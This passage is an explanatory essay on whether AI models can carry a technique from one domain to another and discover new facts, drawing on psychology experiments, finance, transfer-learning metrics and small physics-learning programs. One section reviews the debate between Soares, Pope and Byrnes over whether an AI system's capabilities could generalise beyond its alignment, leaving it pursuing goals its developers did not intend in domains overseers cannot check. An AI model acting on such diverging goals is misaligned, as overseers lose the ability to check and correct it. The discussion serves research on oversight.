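# Can AI learn a technique in one domain and use it to discover facts in another? Laboratory tests and the evidence from current language models

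## What counts as a technique carried from one domain to another

Transfer of learning is the use, in one setting, of something that a person, animal or machine learned in another. Psychologists began formal experiments on it around 1901, and computer scientists have since tried to build it into machines. In the kind of transfer that matters especially for artificial intelligence (AI), a system learns a technique, meaning a procedure for getting answers, in one area (the source domain). It then applies the technique in a different area (the target domain) and reaches a true statement that its training data did not contain. Finding out whether AI systems can do this requires studying today's language models and designing experiments that rule out the several other ways a system could reach a correct answer.

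The wish to test for it early comes from the problem of oversight. People can mark a mathematical proof, or run a program to see whether it works. They cannot so easily check a forecast about a war, or a claim about how an unfamiliar chemical will behave in the body twenty years on. A system that carries methods from work people can check into work they cannot check may come to know things that its overseers do not. With small or present-day systems an experimenter still holds the answer key, and so can find out whether the effect exists, and how strong it is, before much more capable systems arrive. (Whether such transfer would favour a system's capabilities over its good conduct is in dispute.)

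### An example from finance

Wall Street firms often hire physicists. Physics and finance have no subject matter in common on the surface, but physicists can solve differential equations and run simulations with random numbers, and both skills are useful in a bank. In *Deep Transfer via Second-Order Markov Logic*, Davis and Domingos (2008) used this transfer of skills as their example of something people do and learning machines of the time did not.

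A call option, for example, is a contract that gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price on a future date. In *The Pricing of Options and Corporate Liabilities*, Black and Scholes (1973) derived a differential equation for the contract's value today. By changing the variables, they turned it into the equation physicists use for the flow of heat, and they took the solution from a textbook.

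Suppose someone learns to solve the heat equation in a physics course and later works on pricing options. To transfer the technique, she must have learned it, recognise that a problem about share prices has the same form as a problem about heat, and adapt the method so that the contract's payout on its last day takes the place of the starting temperatures. For the result to count as a discovery, she must also reach a true statement that is new to her, in this case a formula for the option's price.

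Black and Scholes actually found their formula by tinkering. *An Equation and Its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) quotes Black's recollection of spending "many, many days" on the equation without solving it, because he did not know the standard methods. Yet he had a bachelor's degree in physics (MacTutor, *Fischer Black*). He and Scholes took an older formula for the value of a warrant (a close relative of the option), replaced the share's expected return with the riskless interest rate, and discounted at the same rate. They then checked by differentiation that the result satisfied their equation. Someone who read only the published derivation would credit the physics. So a correct result, even one published with a textbook technique, is weak evidence of how anyone found it, and the same caution applies to a language model's written working.

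### Noticing that a method applies

Recognition needs separate attention because people are so bad at it. For one experiment in Gick and Holyoak's *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), 27 undergraduates memorised three short stories. In one of them a general cannot send his whole army down any single road to a fortress, because the roads are full of mines, so he splits it into small groups that arrive from all sides at once. The students then had to say how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way. (The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions.)

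Of the 12 students who were told that one of the stories might help, 11 found the answer. Of the 15 who got no hint, 3 did, and 2 of those gave only partial answers and said they had not considered using the stories. Both groups remembered the story about the general about equally well, so memory does not explain the difference. In the earlier experiments, under 10% of students solved the problem without a story. Bauernschmidt's later replication, *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, found that people who read the story but got no hint did no better than people who never saw it. But when Gick and Holyoak dropped the two irrelevant stories, 7 of 17 students found the answer without a hint.

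In a test of AI, a prompt that names the technique, or merely suggests that earlier material may help, removes the step at which people most often fail. Success with such a prompt shows that a model can adapt the method, but does not show whether it would have thought of the method without the prompt.

### Techniques, distance and discovery

A technique is a way of getting answers, such as a procedure for finding the boiling point of any liquid, whereas a fact is an answer, such as the boiling point of water. *Cognitive Psychology and Situated Learning* describes an early psychology experiment that involved a version of this distinction. In 1908, Charles Judd had schoolboys throw darts at an underwater target, which appeared out of place because of the way light bends in water. He explained refraction to half of them. The explanation made no significant difference until the depth of the water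 changed. Then the boys who had heard it did considerably better, presumably because the others had learned an aim that suited only one depth.

Davis and Domingos formalized the idea. One of their examples is the rule that if protein z belongs to complex y, and protein x interacts with z, then x also belongs to y.

Complex(z, y) and Interacts(x, z) ⇒ Complex(x, y)

Put placeholders where the names of the relations stand, and the rule becomes

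r(z, y) and s(x, z) ⇒ r(x, y)

which mentions no proteins. Their program scored patterns of this general kind in one domain, filled the placeholders with relations from another, and tested the rules that came out. It worked between data on yeast proteins and data on university web pages. No fact about yeast is true of a web page. What carried over was a guide to which rules were worth trying, and the new data settled which of them held.

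The distance between two domains is a matter of degree. In *Transfer Learning through Analogy in Games*, Hinrichs and Forbus (2011) define near transfer as transfer between domains so similar that solutions carry over almost verbatim, and far transfer as transfer between domains that share only deeper abstractions. In their example of near transfer, a program learned to feed one city in a strategy game and then had to feed another. For far transfer, they used families of simple games and renamed every relation so that source and target shared no vocabulary. Renaming alone adds little distance, but their games also differed in what a player must do to win.

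In *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), Barnett and Ceci list nine dimensions on which the setting where people learn something can differ from the setting where they use it, including time and place as well as subject matter. They conclude that a single figure for the size of far transfer is misguided. In *Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, using plant biochemistry to think about biodiversity is an example of fairly near transfer, and using it to think about climate policy is farther. Distance has a large effect on transfer in people. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) noted that novices often use one example problem as a guide to another in the same domain, but do so spontaneously much less often when the domains differ and look unlike each other.

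Discovery here means reaching a true, checkable statement that was not in the system's training data, since repeating one that was is only recall. The statement need not be new to science. An experimenter can withhold a well-known law from the training data and see whether the system finds it.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers train it in stages. In pretraining, the largest stage, an algorithm adjusts the numbers on an enormous body of text so that the actual next token becomes more probable, which produces a base model. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a narrower set of examples, such as worked solutions in algebra. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a checker scores the attempts,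 and the algorithm makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable.

A model can learn a technique at any of these stages. Most experimenters control only the later ones, and by then the model has already trained on text about physics, finance and nearly every other subject.

Because a model usually picks its tokens partly at random, it can fail a problem on one attempt and solve it on the next. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 measures how reliably the model solves problems, while pass@64 comes closer to measuring which problems it can solve at all. One score can rise while the other falls. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of the model Qwen3-14B by 2.1 percentage points, but its pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

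### Rival explanations

If a model trained on a technique in physics then does better at finance, the reason may be leakage, meaning that the answers were already in its training data. Gick and Holyoak asked their students whether they already knew the solution to the tumour problem, and discarded the data of those who did. A language model cannot answer that question reliably, and nobody can read all the text it was trained on. The option formula would be a useless test for a current model, because the formula, the heat equation and the link between them are all in print. A published link matters as much as a published answer, because a model that has been trained on text saying that a method from physics works on options does not have to recognise this itself.

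The model may also have learned only the answer format. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gave a small model a strict mathematics score, which required a correct answer in the prescribed format, and a lenient score, which required only a correct answer. A short run of reinforcement learning raised the strict score much more than the lenient one. The researchers then took the starting model and boosted the internal signals that training had strengthened, which mostly concerned formatting such as step breaks. Strict accuracy rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, close to the 17.5% that reinforcement learning had produced. Most of the apparent gain in mathematics was therefore in formatting, but not all of it, since another 2,000 steps of training raised the lenient score from 30.0% to 40.8%.

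The model may instead have improved at everything. An old theory of education, formal discipline, held that exercising a faculty such as memory or reasoning on one subject strengthens it for all subjects, and people valued Latin for that reason. *Cognitive Psychology and Situated Learning* describes how Thorndike and Woodworth tested the theory in 1901 and found that practice at judging the areas of rectangles did not carry over to triangles. Decades later, enthusiasts for the programming language LOGO expected it to improve children's thinking in other areas. The National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000) reports that in many cases students who had learned LOGO did no better on transfer tests than students who had not. General improvement seems to be rarer in people than teachers hoped, but these findings don't rule it out in language models, where extra training might produce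 longer or more careful answers on every subject at once.

The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is elicitation, in which training brings out an ability that the model already had. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), researchers supplied only the first two tokens of each answer and let the base model write the rest. The base model could then score nearly as well as the version trained with reinforcement learning. Two tokens can hardly contain a method of reasoning, so the base model must already have had one. Du and colleagues found something similar with 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right after it. The model without reinforcement learning solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. There is a similar pattern in the recall of stored facts. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning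 gave models a large advantage at recalling facts in up to 64 attempts, but the advantage shrank as the number of attempts approached 256.

Other results are difficult to reconcile with pure elicitation. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a model partway through pretraining and raised both its pass@1 and its pass@32. In *KARL* (2026), an agent did better with two attempts after training than its base model did with sixteen. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a plausible explanation for the conflicting results. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only on tasks that pretraining had not covered heavily, and only when the practice problems were at the edge of the model's competence. If that is right, school mathematics is a poor place to look for newly learned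 techniques in a fully pretrained model, and an unfamiliar domain is a better place.

A model has carried a technique from one domain to another only if it learned the technique in the first domain. An overseer may not care much whether an ability is new or was already there and has only now become visible, since the system can use it either way.

### Measuring the transfer effect

An experimenter can deal with some of these rivals by comparing two versions of the same model, one that has learned the technique and one that has not, on two sets of tasks. The technique should help with the related tasks. It should not help with the control tasks, which have a similar difficulty and format. Write r for the success rate on related tasks and c for the success rate on control tasks, with 1 for the version that has the technique and 0 for the version without it. The transfer effect is then

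D = (r1 − r0) − (c1 − c0)

In an invented example, a model without the technique solves 30% of the related tasks, and the model with it solves 60%. On the control tasks, where the technique is of no use, the rates are 25% and 35%. So D = (60 − 30) − (35 − 25) = 20 percentage points. Because the model also gained 10 points on the control tasks, 10 of the 30 points gained on the related tasks are counted as general improvement or a better grasp of the format.

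Hinrichs and Forbus, by contrast, measured only the first bracket. They ran the same learner with and without knowledge from an earlier game and found a 36% improvement on the first new game, an advantage that faded in later games as the unaided learner caught up. That comparison is fair for a program that carried over nothing else from the earlier game, but for a language model it would not rule out general improvement as the cause.

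D can also be misleading. If training damages the model's performance on the control tasks, so that c falls from 25% to 15% while r stays at 30%, D is 10 points although the model has gained nothing. If c starts at 95%, it has almost no room to rise, and D will be too large. A reader therefore needs all four rates, and enough tasks for each to rule out chance.

The subtraction doesn't remove leakage or elicitation either. If the material used to teach the technique contained the target answers (leakage), or only brought out a method the model already had (elicitation), the model will improve on the related tasks and not on the controls, just as it would if it had learned something new. The experimenter has to control what the model reads to prevent leakage. To check for elicitation, it helps to give the version without the technique a large number of attempts at the related tasks and see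 whether its pass@k stays near zero.

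## Theoretical arguments for and against transfer

A technique learned in one domain helps in another only if the learner assumes it is likely to work there. A small calculation shows how much this assumption helps, and how much it sets the learner back if it is wrong.

### How much evidence a known technique saves

Suppose exactly one of 1,024 procedures works in a target domain, and a learner initially considers them all equally likely. Each bit of evidence can rule out half of the remaining candidates, so the learner needs 10 bits to narrow 1,024 procedures down to the right one.

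Now suppose the learner has already mastered one of these procedures in a source domain, and gives probability s to the idea that the target domain works the same way. It spreads the other 1 − s evenly over all 1,024. The familiar procedure then starts with a probability of s + (1 − s)/1024. If it is the right one, the number of bits the learner needs is

−log2(s + (1 − s)/1024)

For s = 0.5, that comes to about 1 bit instead of 10. For s = 0.01, it is 6.5 bits, so even a small probability that the domains are alike reduces the number of bits by about a third.

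If the right procedure is one of the others, the learner needs 10 − log2(1 − s) bits, which is 11 for s = 0.5. A learner with s = 0.5 therefore saves 9 bits when the domains share a procedure and needs 1 more when they don't, so it needs fewer bits on average if they share one more than about a tenth of the time. With s = 1, it would keep the old procedure whatever the data showed.

The learner has its value of s before it sees any data from the target domain. Two learners that know the same technique and run the same experiments can therefore differ in s, and one will transfer the technique almost at once while the other starts nearly from scratch. In Gick and Holyoak's experiment, most of the students who got no hint were like the second learner. They remembered the general's story but thought it very unlikely to be relevant to the tumour problem, and the hint made it seem more likely.

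The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, show that a learner cannot avoid such assumptions and let the data decide. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) gives a small example with eight possible situations, which can be pictured as the eight ways of labelling three unseen cases yes or no. Whatever the learner predicts, it is right about all three cases in one situation and wrong about all three in another. It makes one mistake in three situations and two mistakes in the other three. If all eight are equally likely, every learner has an expected error of one half, the same as tossing a coin. Wolpert explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that the theorems count only errors outside the training data, so a learner gets no credit for reproducing what it was shown.

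Under the assumption of equal likelihood, knowing which procedure works in physics does not help the learner find the one that works in finance. The old procedure would then be right one time in 1,024, and the learner with s = 0.5 would need almost 11 bits on average, more than a learner with no experience would need.

But that assumption is optional. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real problems share a great deal of structure. The argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given piece of data. Nearly all possible sequences have no description much shorter than themselves, but such sequences are very rare among the data people care about. When data has a short description, a preference for simple answers is enough to make learning possible.

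A preference for short descriptions also favours transfer. Describing the target's procedure from scratch takes 10 bits. With s = 0.5, one opening bit can indicate whether the procedure is the same as before, so the description takes 1 bit if the procedure recurs and 11 if it doesn't. A learner that minimises the combined description length of two domains will therefore reuse the first domain's procedure when it recurs in the second. Whether a trained neural network does this for a particular pair of domains has to be tested by experiment, since the theorems establish only that the network must make some assumption.

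### Matching relations between domains

A learner that knows a thousand techniques can't give each one a probability of one half in every new domain, so it needs a way to tell which technique suits which domain. Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983) gives a theory of what people match when they draw an analogy.

Gentner separates attributes, which describe one object, from relations, which connect two or more. "The sun is yellow" gives an attribute, and "the planet revolves around the sun" gives a relation. To understand the analogy between the solar system and the atom, a person pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron, drops the attributes, and tries to keep the relations:

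Revolves-around(planet, sun) → Revolves-around(electron, nucleus)

In the analogy between the solar system and the atom, people don't conclude that the nucleus is yellow like the sun. They do conclude that it is more massive than the electron, but not that it is hotter, though both are relations. Gentner explains the difference with the principle of systematicity: a relation is more likely to carry over if it belongs to a system of relations that constrain one another. Unlike temperature, mass belongs to such a system. If the planet were heavier than the sun, the sun would revolve around the planet, and if the attraction between them were weaker, they would be farther apart.

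The same principle explains which relations yield useful inferences. Gentner's example compares a warm house in winter to a vessel of water, with heat in the role of water. Suppose someone knows that the vessel has a lid on top and that puncturing the vessel causes the water to flow out. They can infer from the first fact that the house has a roof, and from the second that a hole in the wall will let the heat out. The second inference is more useful, and the fact behind it carries over more readily because a causal relation links the puncture to the flow.

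Techniques fit this account well. A method for solving the heat equation depends on how a quantity's rate of change over time relates to its distribution, and it doesn't use the fact that the quantity is temperature. The theory therefore predicts that a technique can work in any domain, however distant, that contains the whole connected system of relations the technique relies on. Davis and Domingos's rule about proteins, with its placeholders, is a simple case. Computer scientists later turned Gentner's rules into a working program.

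However, the theory has a large gap. Gentner assumes that the learner has already described both domains with the same relations, because allowing merely similar ones would start an endless regress about what makes two relations similar. Someone who thinks of a share price as investors' verdict on a company has no relations to match with those of heat. She must first describe the price as a quantity that drifts at random, and by then she has already made much of the discovery.

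People also have to recall the earlier case. In *Analogy* (2025), Gentner divides transfer into retrieval, mapping and evaluation. She describes a study in which Trench and Minervino tested retrieval using films the participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Participants had to argue for a course of action in a new situation that shared its underlying structure with one in a film. 70% used the film when the new situation also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when it did not. Experts are better at retrieving cases that share only structure with the problem at hand.

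If language models resemble people in this, changing a problem's vocabulary should hurt their ability to retrieve a technique much more than their ability to apply one they are told to use. An experimenter can test this by varying surface and structure separately, with and without a hint. The early evidence Gentner reviews is mixed. GPT-3 did well on one set of analogy problems, but in a later study GPT-3 and GPT-4, both now long out of date, did much worse than people on similar problems that were not in their training data.

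### Combining skills

A language model might acquire its assumptions about which techniques apply where from its training text, in which skills appear in many different combinations. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, built a mathematical theory on this idea. They assume a large set of skills and an enormous set of short passages. A random process picks k skills and produces a passage that a reader can understand only by using all of them. They define a model's competence at a skill as its success rate on multiple-choice questions about passages that need the skill, and its competence at a pair of skills as its success rate on questions about passages that need both.

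The theory takes the scaling laws from experiment and does not explain how training works. These laws describe how prediction error falls as models and training sets grow. Some of this error can never be removed, because writers have real choices about their next word. In one well-known version of the laws, making both the model and the training set ten times larger roughly halves the rest of the error.

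Suppose each passage draws on k random skills and a model fails on 10% of passages. Because the skills are spread over the passages at random, the failures cannot include most of the uses of very many skills, whichever passages they are, so the model must be fairly competent at most skills. Scaling everything up tenfold lowers the failure rate to 5%. If the passages are then joined in twos, at most 10% of the double passages contain a failure, the same share as before, and each double passage draws on k random pairs of skills. The guarantee that held for single skills in the smaller model therefore holds for pairs of skills in the larger one. Another tenfold increase extends it to groups of four, and a third to groups of eight.

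With 10,000 skills, there are about 50 million possible pairs and 416 trillion groups of four. If a training set of ten trillion tokens were cut into passages of 1,000 tokens, each needing eight skills, an average pair would appear more than 5,000 times. (The passage length and the number of skills per passage are invented for illustration.) A model good at pairs may therefore simply have practised them. But fewer than 1 in 500 groups of four could appear anywhere in the text, so a model competent at most of them must be competent at combinations it has never seen. Arora and Goyal run the count for groups of eight, where the possible combinations far outnumber the training tokens.

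Carrying a technique to a new domain looks like a combination of this kind, with the technique as one skill and knowledge of the domain as another. But the theorem assumes that skills are combined at random, and in real text some combinations are much more common than others. For example, methods for random processes appear with share prices far more often than with medieval law. Arora and Goyal allow for separate clusters of text, such as science and newspapers, that draw on the same skills, but they cannot predict how fast a model improves within each. They also state that the guarantee covers only text like the training text. To rule out leakage, an experimenter removes every document that connects the technique with the target domain, which violates the assumption of random mixing. The theory therefore makes unseen combinations unsurprising in general, but it does not predict the outcome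 of that experiment.

The theory predicts that a tenfold larger model will improve at pairs of skills as well as at single skills. If it improved only at single skills, one of the theory's assumptions would have to be wrong, most likely the random mixing or the assumption that multiple-choice mistakes track prediction error.

### Whether capabilities generalise further than alignment

Some researchers expect AI systems to become good at far transfer and think this will be dangerous. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares (2022) argues that a system's capabilities will at some point extend to domains far from its training, but that its alignment, meaning its tendency to pursue what its developers intend, will not.

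Soares argues for the first half of his claim by saying that many different tasks require the same methods of accurate thinking. These methods have a simple common structure, just as arithmetic is the same whether one is counting apples or anything else. Training on almost anything difficult therefore pushes a system towards them, and Soares compares them to a well into which systems slide. A system can use these methods to pursue any goal, and he sees no comparable well that would draw its goals towards ours. His example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that passed on their genes. Their human descendants reached the Moon without having been selected for rocket engineering, but they also invented condoms, which stop them from passing on their genes.

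Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the example. ("Sharp left turn" is Soares's name for the moment when capabilities pull away.) Nearly everything an animal learns in its life is lost when it dies. Pope estimates that a human brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Once culture let people pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they had learned, knowledge could build up about 100,000 times faster than genes could change. Pope thinks human abilities grew rapidly because culture removed this bottleneck. He thinks AI developers have no such bottleneck to remove, since they already put most of their computing power into training one large model. He adds that people became so versatile by gathering knowledge of one field after another. He therefore expects no sudden jump in the range of an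 AI system's abilities without matching training data, and expects competence in a new domain to be hard to reach without data from that domain.

This is a good objection to the analogy, but it doesn't refute the argument about common lessons, which doesn't depend on evolution. If the same methods work in physics and finance, a model could learn them from physics and apply them to finance with very little financial data. Neither author gives a figure for how much financial data the model would need, which is the question raised by the first calculation in this section.

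In a 2025 review of the dispute, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Steven Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but thinks Pope leaves out most of what makes knowledge grow. In Byrnes's view, it grows when people produce ideas, select the good ones, and build on those without limit. Pope explains how people pass ideas on through culture, but says little about how they tell good ideas from bad. Byrnes writes that mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, though no new data has reached them. They can do this because they have a sense of which ideas fit together. AI systems had made comparable progress in chess and formal proof, where a program can check every attempt, but no such program exists for economics or military strategy.

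Byrnes also sets out the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities because it is usually easier to know what one wants than how to get it. A person with no idea how to make a deadly virus can still be against making one, and a model could pick up that preference long before it had the skill. He doubts that this will hold once a system keeps creating new options for itself and finding new ways to see its situation. He argues that evidence from the models of the time could not settle the question, because those models could not permanently revise what they knew by their own judgement.

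These positions imply different results in an experiment that none of the three proposed. Researchers would train a model in one domain on a technique and on a rule of conduct, such as marking every conclusion it has not checked, and then test both in domains increasingly different from the first. Soares's argument implies that the technique will keep working in domains where the model no longer follows the rule, and that training on more source domains will widen the gap between how far each transfers. If Pope is right, the technique should work less well where the model has little data from the target domain, and the rule should transfer about as far as the technique. Byrnes's review suggests a different test, in which the model works in an unfamiliar domain with no checker and no new data, and researchers measure whether its later conclusions are true more often than its earlier ones.

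Soares has made his view hard to test in this way. He has already said that good answers to moral questions from present models would not reassure him, and he expects that most of the available warning signs have already appeared. If a result favoured Pope, Soares could still reply that the model was too weak. Pope did propose a test that anyone could run, which is to combine one of eight alignment methods with one of eleven capability advances and see whether the advance makes the method less effective. He expects some interference that ordinary engineering can repair. But this test concerns changes to how developers build models, not what a model does with a technique in a new domain.

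### Whether a language model can form a new premise

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind makes the most direct argument against discovery by language models. Following the philosopher Charles Peirce, he distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case to get a result. Induction infers a rule from many cases and results. Abduction starts from a surprising result and proposes a cause, or a new rule, that would explain it. Zahavy argues that language models are good at induction and rapidly improving at deduction, but cannot do the kind of abduction that produces new scientific premises.

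Zahavy's example is general relativity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory of gravity had almost no known errors. Experiments had shown to about one part in a billion that a body's resistance to being pushed matches its response to gravity. The only known anomaly was a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have found few errors to reduce, and so no reason to rebuild physics. Einstein got his premise by imagining a man falling from a roof. The man would feel no gravity, so Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same. Zahavy thinks this took a bodily sense of falling, which a model trained on text does not have.

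The history is persuasive, but the conclusion about language models does not follow from it, because an error can also show up as a contradiction between theories. Maxwell's equations give light a fixed speed, Newton's physics has an absolute time, and the two conflict however good the measurements are. Zahavy grants that an AI could flag this contradiction, much as it might flag a bug in a program. He replies that finding a fault is different from knowing how to fix it. That is true, but if an AI can find the fault, the claim that nothing would prompt the search no longer holds.

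Another flaw in the argument is its confusion of training with use. Without prediction errors, training will not adjust the model towards a new theory, but a trained model can still write down a hypothesis without being adjusted. A language model gives some probability, however tiny, to every sequence of tokens, including the sentence in which Einstein equated gravity with acceleration. In the terms of the earlier calculation, the right premise is somewhere on the list. Finding it might take far too many bits in practice, but Zahavy's phrase, "structurally incapable", is a stronger claim than that.

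Zahavy's remaining claim concerns bodily experience. Einstein had no error signal from the data either, so something else must have guided him, and Zahavy may be right that it was physical imagination. He would still need to show that nothing else, such as written descriptions of falling or simulations that the model programs and runs itself, could do the same job. He offers little evidence for this, and some of it is out of date, such as the trouble that 2024 models had with arithmetic. He also limits his proposal to the physical sciences and allows that mathematics may need a different kind of grounding.

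Even if Zahavy is right about new premises, his argument mostly doesn't apply to transfer of technique. He classes as a deduction the idea of modelling a field theory of gravity on Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, so a machine could in principle reach it. That idea carries a technique from one domain to another. The published derivation of the option formula does the same, and it needed no new mathematics.

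In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about AI's record so far, using a different argument. They sort discoveries in physics into new solutions and predictions (Category A), new equations and laws (Category B), and new principles or mathematical frameworks, such as calculus (Category C). AI has produced discoveries in Categories A and B but none in Category C. Unlike Zahavy, they see no fundamental limit on machine creativity, and they point to recent results in mathematics, including an OpenAI model's disproof of a Paul Erdős conjecture, which combined techniques from two fields.

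They think novel ideas are easy to produce and the hard part is judging which are worth pursuing. Leading physicists have an intuition for this but rarely write it down, so little of it appears in a model's training data. Training also draws models towards the consensus of a field, which makes a revolutionary idea look wrong. As a remedy, they suggest a system that proposes temporary axioms, works out the consequences, and revises the axioms when it meets a contradiction. The contradictions would serve as the error signal that Zahavy could not find in the data, as prediction errors do in ordinary training. They also hope that a model trained on many kinds of physical measurement at once would have to find principles common to all of them. That would be transfer on a large scale, but so far it is only a hypothesis.

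An experiment could test the disagreement between Zahavy and Shalyt's group. It would use a model that has never encountered a certain principle, either because the principle belongs to an invented world or because the model's training text predates it, as in recent attempts to have models rediscover relativity. The experimenter would ask the model for a thousand explanations of a puzzle, then ask which are worth pursuing. If Zahavy is right, the principle will not be among the explanations, whereas if Shalyt and colleagues are right, it may well be there, but the model will not pick it as worth pursuing.

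## Small systems that learn physics in simulated worlds

Some of these questions are easier to study in small systems, because their builders know everything that went into them. If a program starts with only the equations of straight-line motion, researchers know it was not given the equations of rotation. But the builders may put more of the answer into the system than they realise.

### Learning rotation from straight-line motion

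The Structure-Mapping Engine is a program that uses Gentner's rules for analogy to match the parts of two descriptions written in formal logic. Falkenhainer's PHINEAS (1988), an early program that learned by analogy, compared simulated behaviours and built a partial, non-numerical theory of an unfamiliar process. Klenk and Forbus used the engine in *Domain Transfer via Cross-Domain Analogy* (2009) to learn equations that give numerical answers.

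Their program starts with the equations of straight-line motion and a library of textbook-style worked solutions, but no equations for rotation. The experimenters then ask it how many turns a centrifuge rotor makes while speeding up steadily from rest to 20,000 revolutions per minute in five minutes. The program fails, so they give it the worked solution.

The program searches its library for a similar solution and finds one about a car that accelerates from rest. The engine then aligns the two solutions step by step. The car's solution uses the first of these equations and the rotor's uses the second:

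d = v₀t + ½at²

θ = ω₀t + ½αt²

Because the equations have the same form, the program matches distance with the angle turned, speed with rate of rotation, acceleration with angular acceleration, and time with itself. It uses these pairs to rewrite the car's equation in rotational terms, and this becomes its starting theory of rotation.

Next, the program compares the theories themselves. The theory of straight-line motion has 41 logical statements and the new theory of rotation has 6, so most of the first has no counterpart in the second. The program fills the gaps with conjectures. For example, the first theory includes v = v₀ + at, so the program conjectures that ω = ω₀ + αt, which it did not copy from the worked solution. Finally, it tries the centrifuge problem again. If its answer matches the one in the worked solution (50,000 turns), it keeps all its conjectures. Otherwise, it erases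 the new theory and starts again with a different example from the library.

Klenk and Forbus compared this program with a "spoon-fed" version, which could not draw analogies but received the correct equations for each problem it failed. They ran the five rotation problems in all 120 orders. Given one worked solution, the analogy program solved every remaining problem. The spoon-fed version solved the second problem 45% of the time and never got above 80%, because one problem needed an equation that none of the others used. The gap was smaller in the opposite direction, from rotation to straight-line motion. The analogy program solved the second problem 60% of the time and the spoon-fed version 40%, and both reached 100% by the fourth.

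The conjectured equations count as discoveries, though small ones, because nobody had given them to the program. But people had done much of the work beforehand. They translated every problem and solution into logic, wrote some of the worked solutions, and hand-coded the rules for deciding, for example, that a ball may be treated as a point. The program also relied on ResearchCyc, a hand-built catalogue of more than 30,000 concepts, which already classed "moving" and "rotating" as two kinds of the same thing. The catalogue and the experimenters had therefore supplied the matching descriptions that Gentner's theory assumes.

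The two domains were also very close. Klenk and Forbus (2013), in *Exploiting persistent mappings in cross-domain analogical learning of physical domains*, tested transfer from straight-line mechanics to the more distant domains of rotation, electricity and heat. The mathematics of these domains is largely the same. Force corresponds to voltage, speed to current, and mass to inductance (a coil's resistance to changes in current), so Newton's F = ma becomes the equation for the voltage across a coil. Some quantities have no counterpart; for example, nothing in the heat problems corresponds to mass.

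The program solved 3 of 15 new problems when it had one attempt to find a useful example among the seven in its library. It solved 12 when the experimenters gave it the right example. Gick and Holyoak's students showed the same pattern with the tumour problem. The cause is known exactly for the program, where every failure to find the right example happened in a filter it uses to save time. The filter counts the terms that two solutions share, and the program examines structure only in the few examples that pass. It could easily have checked the structure of all seven, but the method has to work for libraries far too large for that.

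### A program that stores its theories

Klenk and Forbus's program reasoned about a description of the world that people had written for it. Wu and Tegmark (2019), in *Toward an artificial intelligence physicist for unsupervised learning*, gave their program, the AI physicist, only a list of a ball's positions as it moved around a flat simulated world. The world was divided into regions, each with its own law of motion, such as uniform gravity, a spring or an electromagnetic field. The program had to predict each position from the previous two and work out where one law stopped and the next began.

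It trains several small neural networks at once, under a rule that rewards each network for improving where it is already the best. The networks therefore specialise, roughly one to a region. The program then simplifies each one by looking for the shortest adequate description, so that a fitted value of 1.9999999 becomes 2. In one region with gravity, it ended up with

next x = 2 × (current x) − (previous x) + 0.010882

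which is the formula for constant acceleration in discrete steps. It found the same formula with other constants elsewhere, and merged them into a general law with the constant left open.

The AI physicist stores its successful theories. In a new world, it first tries these theories on the data, then uses new, randomly initialised networks for whatever they do not explain. To measure how much the stored theories help, Wu and Tegmark compared the AI physicist with a "newborn" copy that had the same design but no stored theories. Over a series of 40 worlds, the AI physicist typically needed 15 passes through the data to bring its squared error below 0.01, while the newborn needed 83. To reach an error a hundred times smaller, the AI physicist needed 45 passes and the newborn 330. In a few worlds, the stored theories brought the error below 0.01 without any training.

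The lead shrank at stricter levels of accuracy. To reach an error of one in a million, the AI physicist took 3,895 passes and the newborn took 5,403. With full data, they finished about equally accurate. The store helped more when data was scarce. In 40 further worlds with only 1% of the data, the AI physicist needed 35 passes to reach the first mark, and the newborn needed 235. This fits the calculation in the previous section, where knowing a technique reduced the evidence a learner needed.

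However, these worlds are all made from the same few kinds of force, so the transfer is between similar domains. The system's designers also built in the store and the procedure for consulting it. An ordinary neural network would have to learn such a procedure in training.

### A model that predicts orbits but not forces

Language models are transformers, a general type of neural network with no store of theories and no built-in preference for short formulas. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer that learns to predict the planets also learns the law that moves them. Their historical model was the step from Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses, to Newton, whose law of gravitation explained the ellipses and a great deal else:

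F = Gm₁m₂/r²

A transformer with 109 million parameters trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets and written out as a sequence of positions. The training data totaled 20 billion tokens. For solar systems outside the training data, the model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

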